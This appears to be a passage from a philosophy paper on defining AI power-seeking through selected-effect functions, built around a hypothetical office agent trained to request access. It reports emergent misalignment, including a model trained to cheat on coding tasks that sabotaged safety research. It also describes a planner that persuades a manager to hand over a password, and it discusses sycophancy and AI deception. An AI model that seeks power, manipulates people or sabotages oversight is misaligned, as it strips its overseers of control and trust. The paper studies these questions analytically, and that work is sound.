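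Goode and Griffiths imagine a toy that sorts balls by the light they reflect and lets only red ones through. They think it is correct to say both that there was selection for redness and that there was selection for color. By that standard, training selected for the office agent's request for access and therefore also for power, so the general description is true, but only in a weak sense. Saying that the behavior is "for power" in this sense is misleading, just as it would be misleading to tell someone that the toy selects for color without mentioning that it rejects blue balls. People who ask whether a behavior is for power want to know whether other kinds of power would have worked as well.

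We can test for that by looking at the breadth of the training. If training reinforced one disposition in settings where access, money and computing power were each useful, the general description fits that disposition better than it fits a habit that only ever got folders opened. Shea's requirement of robustness is a precedent. Dretske made a related point about bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim down to oxygen-free mud. If the bacteria have only one way of finding the mud, nothing settles whether the magnets are for finding the mud or for finding magnetic north.

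The important word in the test is "one". Suppose a second agent handles three kinds of job in equal numbers. Office jobs go better with wider access, purchasing jobs with a larger budget, and data jobs with more computing time. In each kind, opening with a request for the useful resource adds 0.30 to the average reward, and the grader neither rewards nor penalizes the request itself. The agent asks 10 percent of the time at first and 98 percent of the time in all three kinds after 20 training steps. Training could have strengthened three separate habits, or a single disposition to ask for more resources.

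Retraining the agent with only the access requests refused would help show whether it has three separate habits or one disposition. If each habit has its own weight, asking for access never gains an advantage and its probability stays at 0.10, while the other two habits still reach 0.98. If one disposition has a single weight, its advantage is the average over the three kinds of job, (0 + 0.30 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.20. After 20 steps the agent asks with probability 0.86 in every kind of job, including the office jobs, where asking never helped. The advantage from asking for money and computing time explains those office requests, and "resources that are useful for many things" describes what training selected for better than any single resource does. A real network would probably ask for access with a probability between 0.10 and 0.86, because its habits share some weights but not all.

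Passing the test doesn't fully settle the matter, because the single disposition might be one of turning to the person in charge. The company could check this by including jobs in which asking a person brings some benefit other than power, such as a signature on finished work, and jobs in which the agent can gain resources without asking anybody. A narrower description that lists the resources, such as "for access, money or computing time", will also always fit. Dretske saw this difficulty with the bacteria, because an animal with two ways of detecting the mud might just be detecting one cue or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he therefore required the animal to be able to learn any number of new routes to the same thing. The corresponding requirement for an AI system would be that its disposition also extends to new kinds of resource as training introduces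 them. Each addition makes the list harder to defend as the better description, though no finite number of settings rules it out.

The original office agent fails the test. Only access led to reward in its training, so there is no basis for saying that the function of its request is to gain power, except in the weak sense that access is a form of power.

### Traits that arrive with a character

Counterfactual training shows what rewarded a habit. But a habit can also spread without being rewarded, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a reason this could happen in language models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, they argue that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting human writing requires it. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that users talk to. When training reinforces a response, the model becomes more like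 a character who would have given it, so it can also acquire that character's other traits without being rewarded for them.

Their main evidence is *emergent misalignment*. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, though nothing in the training rewarded such wishes. Marks and colleagues argue that someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training made a malicious character more probable. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the same idea, similarly reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination.

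In Sober's terms, there was selection for passing the coding tests and selection of the desire for domination. The desire came along with the character, as a ball's color comes along with the ball. Training didn't keep the desire because it brought the model power, so the desire doesn't have the selected-effect function of gaining power, however worrying it may be. If the model were trained further in an environment where the desire did bring power, and the power brought reward, the desire would then acquire that function, much as feathers became useful for flight.

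The office agent's training could have the same kind of side effect. In its pretraining text, the people who ask for access before starting work include careful employees who respect the rules and ambitious ones who like having access to everything. If reinforcing the request makes the ambitious character more likely, the agent may also start asking for bigger budgets, although no budget ever helped it finish a job. An observer would see one general disposition to acquire resources. That disposition would fail the breadth test, though the observer might think it passes, because the test is about the range of settings in which training reinforced the disposition, and training reinforced only requests for access.

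Several 2026 papers suggest that this kind of spread is common and partly predictable, although they mostly train models on written examples instead of using reward. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trait inside and outside the domain they were trained in. On a suitable scale, the two rates often fall along a straight line across models and training settings. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports on 120 models, each trained under one of 15 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" tended to transfer to other prompts, while behavior learned under prompts further from the model's default character tended not to. An agent trained as an ordinary assistant may therefore carry its habits into more settings than one trained in an unusual role. *Story Imprinting*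 (2026) found that models can even take on traits from human characters in stories they were trained on.

Marks and colleagues also describe a remedy called *inoculation prompting*, which can also serve as a test. If the training instructions explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. The company could repeat its agent's training with a line in every job description telling the agent to ask for access first. Asking for access would then show only that the agent follows instructions. If the agent no longer requests bigger budgets after this run, those requests probably came with the character rather than being selected for.

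The persona selection model also complicates the four training runs in the table. The calculation assumes that the probability of asking depends only on what asking earns, so it stays at 0.10 when both paths are cut. In a real network, training might reinforce careful record-keeping, and requests might become more common because a careful character does both. If so, the probability would rise even in the run with both paths cut. A rise there from 0.10 to 0.25 would be an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds that didn't come from what asking earns. The company would have to subtract that amount from the increases in the other runs before dividing the rest between access and the grader.

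It is uncertain how much of an agent's behavior the model explains. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions inside a network that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the finished network, which supports the idea that later training mostly adjusts existing characters. But Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training after pretraining could teach a network new behavior that belongs to no character. For example, they suggest that a system trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism for switching to whichever character the current user finds most engaging. Training would have selected the switching because it keeps users engaged, even if none of the characters had that goal, and someone who examined only the characters' motives would miss this.

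## Deciding whether the function amounts to an aim

If the company's experiments show that the function of the office agent's request is to gain access, it doesn't follow that the agent aims at access, let alone at power. A heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart isn't trying to do anything. An aim belongs to a whole system, and we can judge each of the system's actions by whether it serves that aim.

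Functions and goals are also distinct in animals, as Okasha explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022). A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. A behavior can have both, and the two may differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day as the light changes. Larry Wright thought the goal was to keep the light around them constant, which an experimenter can check with lamps, and the function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the movement more likely helps them avoid predators. Either way, the plankton follow the light, but natural selection favored the behavior for something correlated with the light. The office agent might likewise be guided by the words "access granted" in the administrator's reply, although training preserved the request because folders opened.

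### Learning to peck at red pellets

Fred Dretske's theory of action is a good place to start because it asks for so little. As Butlin sets it out, something that a system does counts as an action if

- an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment,
- the system learns to produce the behavior when it is in that state, and
- it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

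A bird that pecks at various things might find that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already goes into a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. Learning connects that state to pecking because pecking in that state brought food. Dretske would say that the state now represents red pellets, and that the pecking is an action because this "belief" helps to explain it.

Dretske's theory excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change color in midsummer, because neither learned its response. Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same connection, so it isn't clear why learning should matter so much. Butlin accepts Dretske's learning requirement without fully defending it. Räz (2016) defends it in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, arguing that an agent must control what it does and that control comes from learning.

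Butlin's own objection is that the theory is too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. During training it develops patterns of activity that correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation it learns to answer "panda" when they occur. It meets all three conditions, yet we wouldn't naturally say that it pursues a goal. This objection appeals to intuition, and Dretske could accept that AlexNet acts in some thin sense. But the bird's learning does differ from AlexNet's, and Butlin's positive account is about that difference.

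### Learning what an action leads to

When the bird eats a pellet, it changes its surroundings and what it can do next, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on the next picture. Butlin therefore requires an agent's learning to be sensitive to the *instrumental value* of its outputs. Information about how its outputs affect its later inputs must influence the learning. The learning must also work to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode, such as a game or an office job, and not just after the next output. A robot that follows a programmed route through a maze makes moves that are useful later, but it isn't an agent either, because it didn't learn them.

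Q-learning fairly obviously meets this condition, since its estimate for each action includes the value of the next state. Some other methods go further and build a model of what follows each action, then look several steps ahead before choosing.

In *Monte Carlo control*, a simpler method, the system completes many jobs without changing its policy and records the total reward that followed each action. It then averages these totals and switches to the actions with the highest averages. With the earlier figures, jobs that began with a request would average 0.80 and the others 0.50, so the system would start to begin every job with a request. It never stores the fact that requests open folders. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because the open folders affected the totals from which it learned. The office agent learned by policy gradient, which similarly credits the request with the result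 of the whole job, so it also counts as an agent.

Systems that solve *bandit problems* generally don't pass this test. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, the system repeatedly chooses among several levers, each with its own chance of paying out. It has to learn which lever is best, but pulling one doesn't change the situation it faces next, so it can't learn to create later opportunities.

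The earlier calculation with two ways to open a job was a bandit problem, with one choice and one reward. That was enough to work out how fast requests spread, but a system that faced only that choice would have no goal on Butlin's account. In an office job, the agent's next command depends on the administrator's reply, which arrives in the middle of the job. Describing any such job as a single long output with a single score would turn the agent's whole training into a bandit problem, but it would leave out that dependence.

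Butlin argues that language models that have only been through pretraining aren't agents, because their guesses during training never affect what text comes next. A chatbot's own words do become part of its input when people use it, but the model didn't learn to choose words for that effect. He thinks a language model could learn this only if its training included such effects and some way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning provides both, even for a model that only writes answers, because each word becomes part of the input for the next and the score covers the whole answer. Butlin doesn't judge these models individually, but they seem to meet his conditions for agency.

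Butlin judges whether a system is an agent by how its outputs came about, so the office agent is still an agent after the company freezes its weights and it stops learning. He also thinks systems become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what they do.

### Every agent has the same goal

Butlin holds that a system has goals if and only if it is an agent in this sense. He identifies the goal with what the learning process promotes, which is greater reward over an episode. On his account, the office agent therefore aims at cumulative reward rather than power. Gaining access is at most the function of one of its dispositions, or a means to the goal.

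The same would be true of an agent that had learned to hand back its permissions because the check rewarded that. Every system that learns in this way has a goal of the same form, so Butlin's account can't distinguish the ones that aim at power from the ones that don't. The exception is a system whose score measures power, as in a strategy game that awards points for territory.

Reward is also a strange aim for this agent, since it stays outside the model and usually ends with training. Butlin can answer that he is describing a standard of success that comes from the system's history, not something the system has in mind. He says his account isn't meant to capture what it is for a person to act with a goal in mind, or for an animal's behavior to be goal-directed rather than habitual. This answers the objection, but it means a goal in his sense gives us no reason to expect the agent to seek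 reward.

Many researchers in reinforcement learning accept the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal as the maximization of some reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the field's dogmas. Even if the hypothesis is true, it concerns how to write a goal down. An engineer might be able to express "keep the office tidy" as a reward without the resulting system having reward as its goal.

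Taking the agent's goal to be whatever the reward measured, here finishing jobs, would soften Butlin's result, but it only replaces one goal with another, and access is still just a means. The training history doesn't rule out this reading, because finishing jobs and earning reward lie on the same causal chain, and experiments that cut links in the chain can't show which of them is the goal.

A means can also be an aim. Someone saving for a house aims to have money in the bank, and biologists treat finding food as an intermediate goal toward survival and reproduction. So the agent may aim at access even if access is only a means to something else. We need to know when a whole system aims at an intermediate step.

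### Reaching the same result from different places

Shea's *task functions* are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that something such as feedback has stabilized. They are relevant to whether a function amounts to an aim because they belong to the whole system rather than to its parts.

A squirrel raiding a bird feeder crawls along a thin branch, loses its balance in the wind, recovers and gets past the collar meant to keep it out. Getting the nuts is clearly a robust outcome. A ball that shook itself constantly would also get to the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere, but Shea doesn't count this as robust, because the ball shakes in the same way whatever happens to it. He doesn't require a variety of methods, so a plant that scatters its seeds in every direction can qualify if it responds to several signs that the season is right.

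The idea goes back to Ernest Nagel, who thought that a goal-directed system can reach its goal by different routes and persists when something disturbs it. Okasha doubts that any definition of this kind can work, because behavior alone rarely settles what the goal is. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl can look goal-directed, and a salmon may swim toward a home stream that has dried up. Shea's requirement of stabilization helps with the marble. Past arrivals at the bottom don't explain why the marble rolls, whereas the squirrel has its habits partly because they brought it food.

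The office agent's request, as described so far, is more like the shaking ball than the squirrel. The agent makes it at the start of every job, whoever is in charge. Suppose the company tries the agent in 40 unfamiliar offices. The agent sends its usual message in all of them and gets access only in the 10 that have an administrator who reads such messages. Gaining access is then at best a marginal task function. Suppose a second agent finds out who controls the permissions, fills in a form where there is one, and tries again with more detail after a refusal. It gets access in 36 of the offices. If training reinforced these methods because they gained access, then gaining access is a task function of this agent.

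The second agent doesn't have to represent access as a goal. Shea says that robust outcomes don't always depend on represented goals. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way. Experiments show that they follow a simple rule about whether they can see horizontal lines. This rule gets them to their prey robustly without a plan, although they seem to scan the terrain and plan a route before setting out. An agent could similarly gain access in all sorts of offices by following a few simple rules about forms and job titles.

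A task function is therefore the closest a system can come to having an aim without representing what it aims at. The outcome here is still access, not power, because access is the only resource training rewarded. Shea also says robustness comes in degrees, so there may be no sharp point at which a habit of asking becomes a task function.

### When the result loses its value

Psychologists who study animals have a stricter test, called *outcome devaluation*. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some. They then return the rat to the lever, usually without delivering any food, so that it can't learn anything new during the test. If the rat presses less than before, its pressing depended on the value of the food, but if it presses just as much, it is pressing out of habit.

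The psychologist Anthony Dickinson sets two criteria for goal-directed action. The first is that the action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal. The second, the *instrumental criterion*, is that it must be sensitive to the causal link between the action and the outcome. If food starts to depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn that. Dickinson thinks rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the instrumental criterion is too demanding. He takes it to require, in effect, a mental representation of the link between action and outcome, and he thinks an animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn causal relationships of this kind.

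The company can run a version of this test on its frozen agent by adding a sentence to the job description saying that all the files the job needs are already open. If the agent's requests drop from 98 percent of jobs to 5 percent, the requests depended on access being useful for the job. If they stay at 98 percent, the obvious conclusion is that the request is a habit.

That conclusion would be too hasty, because an agent that wanted access for its own sake would also keep asking, whether or not the job needed the files. To tell the two cases apart, the company has to devalue access itself, much as experimenters sometimes devalue a food by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand. It could do this by giving the agent every permission and telling it so.

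| | The job needs no extra access | The agent already has full access | Requests no longer work, but a form does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is a habit | Asks | Asks | Keeps asking |
| Access is a means to finishing jobs | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Uses the form when the job needs it |
| Access is an end in itself | Asks | Doesn't ask | Uses the form for every job |

For the last column, which applies the instrumental criterion, the company would first have to let the agent find out about the form, say from a note in its instructions. Real results would probably fall between these rows. Unlike a rat, a language model might also read "all the files are already open" as a polite instruction not to ask, and comply without considering what access is worth. The company should also try a sentence that mentions access without changing its value, such as one saying that administrators review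 permissions every month.

An agent that doesn't represent access at all would fall in the top row, so its request would have a function without the agent having an aim. Falling in either of the other rows would be evidence that something inside the agent tracks access and its uses. Even falling in the bottom row wouldn't show that the agent aims at power in general. Still, an agent there would worry the company more than one in the top row, although the two do the same thing at the start of an ordinary job.

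### Whether the habits pull together

A single disposition may pass these tests without showing what goal the system as a whole has. According to Okasha, when biologists describe an animal as if it were pursuing a goal, they assume that its traits serve a single overall end, which he calls *unity of purpose*. The assumption sometimes fails. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The ant's foraging helps the ant, but its climbing helps the fluke, which must get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. No single goal of the ant's explains both behaviors, although each makes sense by itself.

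A function belongs to one trait, so we can establish that the office agent's request is for gaining access without looking at anything else the agent does. To say that the agent aims at power, we would need to look at its other behavior. Suppose the check also rewards leaving things tidy, the agent has learned to give back all its extra permissions at the end of each job, and it turns down larger budgets when managers offer them. Those habits limit its power, so "the agent aims at power" would describe it poorly, even if we had proved that the request was for gaining access. "The agent aims to finish jobs and leave no mess" would cover all three habits.

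Unity of purpose is a matter of degree, and Okasha allows for minor exceptions. He offers it as a condition for treating an evolved organism as an agent, so applying it to a program stretches it a little. It is still a sensible warning, because researchers who look for power-seeking will tend to collect the habits that fit.

### The same behavior with a different past

Butlin makes goals depend on history, which has consequences that many people find hard to accept. He says, for example, that the imitator, which engineers train on records of what a reinforcement learner did, isn't an agent and so has no goals, even if it behaves just as the learner does. In his view, describing the imitator's actions as means to an end is just a way of interpreting the task that the engineers set.

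Two systems could then do the same things in the same offices, though only one had an aim. A defender of Butlin can reply that very different mechanisms may produce the same behavior. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two neural networks that output the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended search experiment, and the other from conventional training by gradient descent. Their internal representations differ radically, and the paper suggests that such differences can affect how well a network generalizes and continues to learn. So the copy of the office agent may well differ from the original in ways that haven't yet shown in its behavior.

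But this reply distinguishes the systems by their current properties. History then matters only as evidence of how a system works inside, whereas Butlin needs it to matter in its own right. If engineers found the same mechanism in the copy as in the original, the reply would not help.

A copied agent meets the conditions of Shea's account more easily. He notes that when people learn a behavior by watching others, without feedback of their own, a stabilizing process may still explain it, because the behavior may have spread through their group by cultural evolution. Companies that keep copying agents that finish jobs are arguably running a stabilizing process too. Gaining access could then be a task function of the copy, if the copy gains access robustly, even though its own training never rewarded it for access.

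### Two models with identical weights

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an exact physical replica of him. This replica, known as Swampman, raises the same difficulty as Millikan's accidental double. In an AI version, suppose one company trains an agent by reinforcement learning on office jobs, and another company's agent, trained only on records, happens to end up with exactly the same weights. This would never happen in practice, but the supposition rules out any hidden difference between the agents. On Butlin's account, only the first agent has a goal, even though both would respond to any message in the same way.

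Butlin accepts the verdict for Swampman, who he thinks would not be an agent at first. Shea accepts something similar, but his version is easier to accept because a swamp creature would begin learning at once and soon acquire task functions. Shea imagines two such monkeys, one that reaches for the grapes it sees and another that reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they are created, he argues, nothing makes one of them right and the other wrong. After a few meals, the first monkey's way of reaching has fed it and the second's hasn't, and then there is something for each to get right. But if the second office agent's company freezes its weights before deployment, the agent won't learn from its successes, so it might do the same work as the other agent for years without acquiring a function for any of it.

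Defenders of the historical theories usually reply that we shouldn't trust intuitions about such cases. Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, reports that Millikan and others argue that science groups things that are alike for a good reason, as members of a species are alike because of their common ancestry. On their view, Swampman resembles us only because a philosopher stipulated that he does, so we can learn nothing about the group from him. A commenter on the forum post *Teleosemantics and Swampman* similarly argues that anyone who imagines a swamp creature with a working mind has done the selecting themselves. The same could be said of anyone who imagines two training runs that happen to reach the same weights.

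Richmond agrees that Swampman can't serve as a counterexample, but he thinks the story can still show which facts a scientific explanation relies on, just as removing part of a brain can show whether a task depends on it. If one laboratory studied Davidson and another studied Swampman, without knowing which was which, they would record the same behavior, build the same models of memory and navigation, and make equally good predictions. If explanations that appeal to representations work just as well without the history, they didn't depend on it. Richmond limits this conclusion to explanations of how a system does what it does, since explaining how it came to be that way does require its history.

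When a company asks why its agent keeps requesting access, the answer lies in training, so the function of the requests should depend on history. But an aim is supposed to tell us how the agent will choose among actions, and agents with identical weights choose identically whatever their histories. It therefore seems better to judge aims by tests on the finished system, such as outcome devaluation, and to use history only for functions. We would have to give up Butlin's idea that the same history supplies both functions and aims. He could object that we would also lose the standard by which the agent's actions succeed or fail. But if the agent changes its behavior whenever access stops being useful for the job, finishing the job already provides a standard.

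On Rosa Cao's account, a system's functions depend on the forces shaping it rather than on past selection. Two models with the same weights in the same training environment would be under the same pressures, so they would have the same functions. This seems right for systems that are still learning. It is less clear what the account implies for a frozen model that nothing is shaping any longer, or for one that two companies place in different environments. Shea objects more generally that if functions didn't depend on the past, there would be too many of them, because nearly anything might be stabilized in some circumstances.

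The training record is worth having whichever side is right. Trott (2026), in *How a model got its weights*, argues for studying how language models change during training, and one can accept that without holding that a model's history is part of what makes something its aim.

### Whether functions need goals first

So far we have settled the request's function first and asked about aims afterwards. Tugby thinks that functions depend on goals. He develops Christopher Boorse's theory that a part performs a function at a given time if what it is doing then contributes to a goal of its system. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs the function of protecting a soldier on that one occasion. A part *has* a function if it makes the same contribution often enough. Boorse accepts that if most people wore glasses, holding them up would become a normal function of the nose. Selected functions are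 a special case, since a trait that helps organisms toward the goal of survival and reproduction will tend to spread.

On this theory, we can't say what the office agent's request is for until we know the agent's goal. If the goal is to finish jobs, the request performs its function in the 30 jobs out of 100 that involve a locked folder. Boorse admits that he can't say exactly how often something must perform a function to have it in general, so it isn't clear whether gaining access is a general function of the request. If the agent has no goals, the request isn't for anything, no matter what training rewarded. The request could be for power only if power served a goal the agent already had, which would make the selected-effects argument from function to aim circular.

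A selected-effects theorist doesn't have to accept this order. Tugby's main reason for it is that some functions, such as a sea turtle's use of its flippers to dig, may have no history of selection. The agent's request does have such a history, which explains why the agent asks, and this explanation doesn't refer to goals.

Okasha also gives a reason to be wary of basing functions on goals. Biologists routinely use the word "function", but he suspects that the things people call goal-directed, from a tadpole growing into a frog to a person writing an article, may have little in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing a goal. Experiments in psychology suggest that people readily see purposes where there are none. He thinks the best hope for an objective account of goal-directedness is that such systems contain an inner state, conscious or not, that represents the end and helps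 bring it about. By that standard, a system that never represents power can't aim at it.

Tugby takes the opposite view, that goal-directedness is a real and irreducible feature of many things, grounded in their dispositions. He counts thermostats as goal-directed, and perhaps the water cycle too. On this view the office agent almost certainly has goals, but having a goal would not distinguish an agent that will seek more power from one that won't.

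## Comparing the verdicts with other definitions of power-seeking

The behavioral, causal and motivational definitions of power-seeking all handle the office agent awkwardly. We can now set a selected-effect definition beside them:

*A disposition of a trained system is power-seeking if and only if it persists because, in training, its gaining power led to reward.*

The definition applies to single dispositions, so the agent's habit of asking for access could qualify even if the agent as a whole does not aim at power. The phrase "persists because" excludes dispositions that are only by-products of another change, such as a disposition to request bigger budgets that spread only because training made the agent's character more ambitious.

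A disposition is power-seeking without qualification only if it also passes the breadth test. The office agent's request fails that test, so it is power-seeking only in the weak sense. We also have to choose a measure of power. Turner and colleagues average over possible rewards, and they point out that the result depends on which rewards are included. If we consider only a reward function that gives reward for being shut down, then being shut down is the most powerful position. They therefore prove results that hold for most ways of choosing the rewards.

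A disposition can meet the definition however little power it gains. Thorstad contrasts ordinary ways of pursuing power, such as hoping to be paid every month, with seeking total control over humanity, which hardly anyone does. An argument that AI will disempower us needs evidence about how much power systems will pursue, and showing that they meet this definition doesn't provide it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes close to the selected-effect definition when it predicts that training will probably reinforce habits such as acquiring resources and seeking influence, because they are useful. Its example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which it treats as influence-seeking reinforced by human feedback. This example is doubtful under the selected-effect definition, because raters may simply have rewarded answers that agreed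 with them, without the chatbot first gaining any power. Sycophancy would qualify if, for example, agreeing early in a conversation won a rater's trust and the rater later approved a weak answer because of that trust.

### Five cases

The definitions come apart most clearly on the following cases.

- **Accident.** While tidying a shared drive, the office agent mistypes a setting and opens the payroll files to itself.
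- **Office agent.** It asks for wider access at the start of a job, and the administrator agrees.
- **Planner.** A company trains a system to schedule deliveries, in jobs that never offer it extra money or permissions. After deployment, the system works out that more deliveries would arrive on time if it controlled the purchasing account, and it persuades a manager to hand over the password.
- **Refused requests.** The office agent moves to an office where the administrator turns down every request.
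- **Copied requests.** A language model that has only been through pretraining continues an office worker's correspondence. It asks for wider access because office workers in its training text often do, and it gets it.

| Case | Selected-effect definition | Causal definition | Motivational definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | Yes | No |
| Office agent | Yes, for access | Yes | Probably not |
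| Planner | No | Yes | Yes |
| Refused requests | Yes, for access | No | Probably not |
| Copied requests | No | Yes | Probably not |

There is no column for behavioral definitions such as that of Azarm and colleagues, because their verdict depends on what each job requires.

The selected-effect definition excludes the typing error because nothing in training made the error more common. But suppose the agent had made the same slip in 1 of every 100 tidying jobs during training, and that having the payroll files open had raised its average reward by 0.30. Under the natural gradient, the log-odds of the slip would start at −4.60 and rise by 0.30 per step, so after 16 steps the agent would make the slip in more than half of its tidying jobs. By then the slip would have the same kind of history as the request for access, and it would be wrong to call it an accident. The causal definition gives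 the same verdict on the slip before and after this training.

**Refused requests.** A request that is always refused leaves the agent no more powerful than before, so the causal definition excludes it. (Under Turner and colleagues' formal definition, an action seeks more power than another if it leads to *at least* as much, so two actions that lead to equal power each count as seeking more than the other. The table uses a stricter reading, which requires an increase.) The selected-effect definition counts these requests because of what they did in training. This fits the ordinary meaning of "seek", since a prospector can seek gold for a lifetime without finding any. But the definition will sometimes flag a habit that does no harm.

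Pretraining never gave the model any access, so it can't have selected the copied requests for their success in gaining access. Someone who prefers Millikan's theory might still count them as power-seeking, because they are copies of office workers' successful requests. The definition refers to the system's own training because the company needs to know what to change, which is the text for a copied habit and the reward for a reinforced one. If later reinforcement learning rewarded the model for gaining access, the verdict would change to yes.

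The selected-effect definition excludes accidents, like the motivational definitions, and doesn't require the system to represent a goal, like the causal definition. But the set of cases it covers doesn't fall between theirs. The planner counts as power-seeking on the motivational definitions but not on the selected-effect definition, and the refused requests count on the selected-effect definition but not on the causal one.

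### Why the planner matters

Most writers on AI risk have systems like the planner in mind. Tarsney, for instance, describes agents that have goals and beliefs and do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A definition of power-seeking that excludes such systems is seriously limited, and it could mislead people in an existing debate. Some skeptics say that humans seek power because evolution often selected for power-seeking directly, and that AI systems won't share this history. Carlsmith replies that some versions of this objection ignore the reason for concern, which is that a capable planner can see that power would help it. If the selected-effect definition were the only one, the skeptics would be right by definition, because a planner without that history wouldn't count as seeking power.

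The planner's motive has a history of selection, but it was selected for its effects on deliveries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a motivation as a pattern that "votes" for the actions it believes will lead to some result, and training selects the pattern if the resulting behavior causes its selection. On this model, a motive can survive training for one kind of behavior and later vote for another. The planner's motive voted for sensible schedules in training, and voted for taking over the purchasing account only once it had the chance.

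The motivational and selected-effect definitions agree on one kind of planner, which Carlsmith mentions in a footnote and sets aside. A system might come to want power for its own sake because having power correlated with good performance in training. If having power caused the reward, the system is power-seeking under both definitions.

Millikan's derived functions offer a way to count the original planner as power-seeking. Training kept the system's ability to make plans because its plans got deliveries made on time. The plan to control the purchasing account is a product of that ability, so it inherits the function of getting deliveries made on time. We could add that the plan has the function of gaining control as a step toward this. But we can only know that from the plan's content, and a system with such a plan already represents gaining power as something to bring about. The definition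 then becomes a motivational one with a selection history added. It seems clearer to ask separately whether training rewarded a disposition for the power it gained and whether the system plans to gain power.

### The same dispute about deception

Philosophers have had a similar argument about deception. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This doesn't fit female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond, presumably without any intentions about what the males believe. Biologists usually drop the intention and call a signal deceptive if it carries false information, benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

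Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, think the payoffs are a mistake too, because people tell white lies that help the listener, and a few tell lies that only cost them. They propose that something is deceptive if

- it has the selected-effect function of causing misinformation, or of keeping someone from learning something, and
- it does cause this.

Their main test is the *error condition*, which requires a definition to tell deception from mistakes. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts the dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin that mistakes something for a predator may also mislead the group, but its call isn't deceptive, because calls made on seeing what looks like a predator have persisted by being right often enough. Our typing error and request for access differ in the same way.

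Their second clause is there because "deceive" is a success word, like "convince". A lie that nobody believes meets only the first clause, so it is only an attempt at deception. "Seek" is not a success word, so the selected-effect definition of power-seeking has no matching clause, and the refused requests still count as power-seeking.

Artiga and Paternotte leave payoffs out of the definition of deception, though they accept that deception tends to benefit the deceiver and harm the target, and that researchers can use this to find it. We could treat the harm done by power-seeking in the same way, as a common result that helps investigators decide where to look but isn't part of the definition. Carlsmith grants that some power-seeking is fairly harmless even when it comes from faulty objectives, as with a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows instructions.

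Artiga and Paternotte also answer an objection that applies to AI. Targets evolve to detect deception and deceivers evolve to escape detection, so deceptive traits may never be stable enough to acquire a function. They reply that a trait needs only a recent history of selection and doesn't have to spread to the whole population. Developers and AI systems may be in a similar race. Carlsmith expects training to select strongly against observable power-seeking, so a disposition to hoard permissions might spread in jobs where nobody checks and decline in jobs where somebody does. The disposition would still be power-seeking if the power it gains keeps it from disappearing.

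Defenders of the functional view have extended it to people who mislead others without meaning to. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils because Venetians admired large, dark eyes. One plausible explanation is that pupils widen when a person looks at someone attractive, so the women appeared to be interested in whoever was looking at them. If so, the practice worked by creating a false impression, although the women only wanted to be beautiful and did not know why it worked. Similarly, the office agent's training could have produced a habit that finishes jobs by gaining access, even if nothing in the agent represents access as the means.

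In the human case, though, Artiga and Paternotte also let intentions create functions. They think Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship had the function of causing a false belief because he intended it to, even without a history of selection. Applied to power-seeking, this would include the planner, because it intended its request for the password to gain it power. They cover both sources partly because it can be hard to tell whether animals such as monkeys are deceiving intentionally. The same is true of AI agents, so the wider definition would suit an incident report written before anyone knows the cause. It is less useful to an engineer fixing the problem, because retraining with different rewards addresses the source of the office agent's habit, but the planner's training never rewarded power.

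### Does history separate deception from error?

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann argues that we can't define the more sophisticated kinds of AI deception without referring to internal states. Thormann calls a definition behavioral if it doesn't mention anything like a belief or desire in the deceiving system, and discusses two, by Christian Tarsney and Leonard Dung. Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs away from what they would think with all the relevant information and enough time. Dung says a system can deceive if it causes false beliefs because they serve its goals, where its "goals" are whatever helps us explain and predict its behavior.

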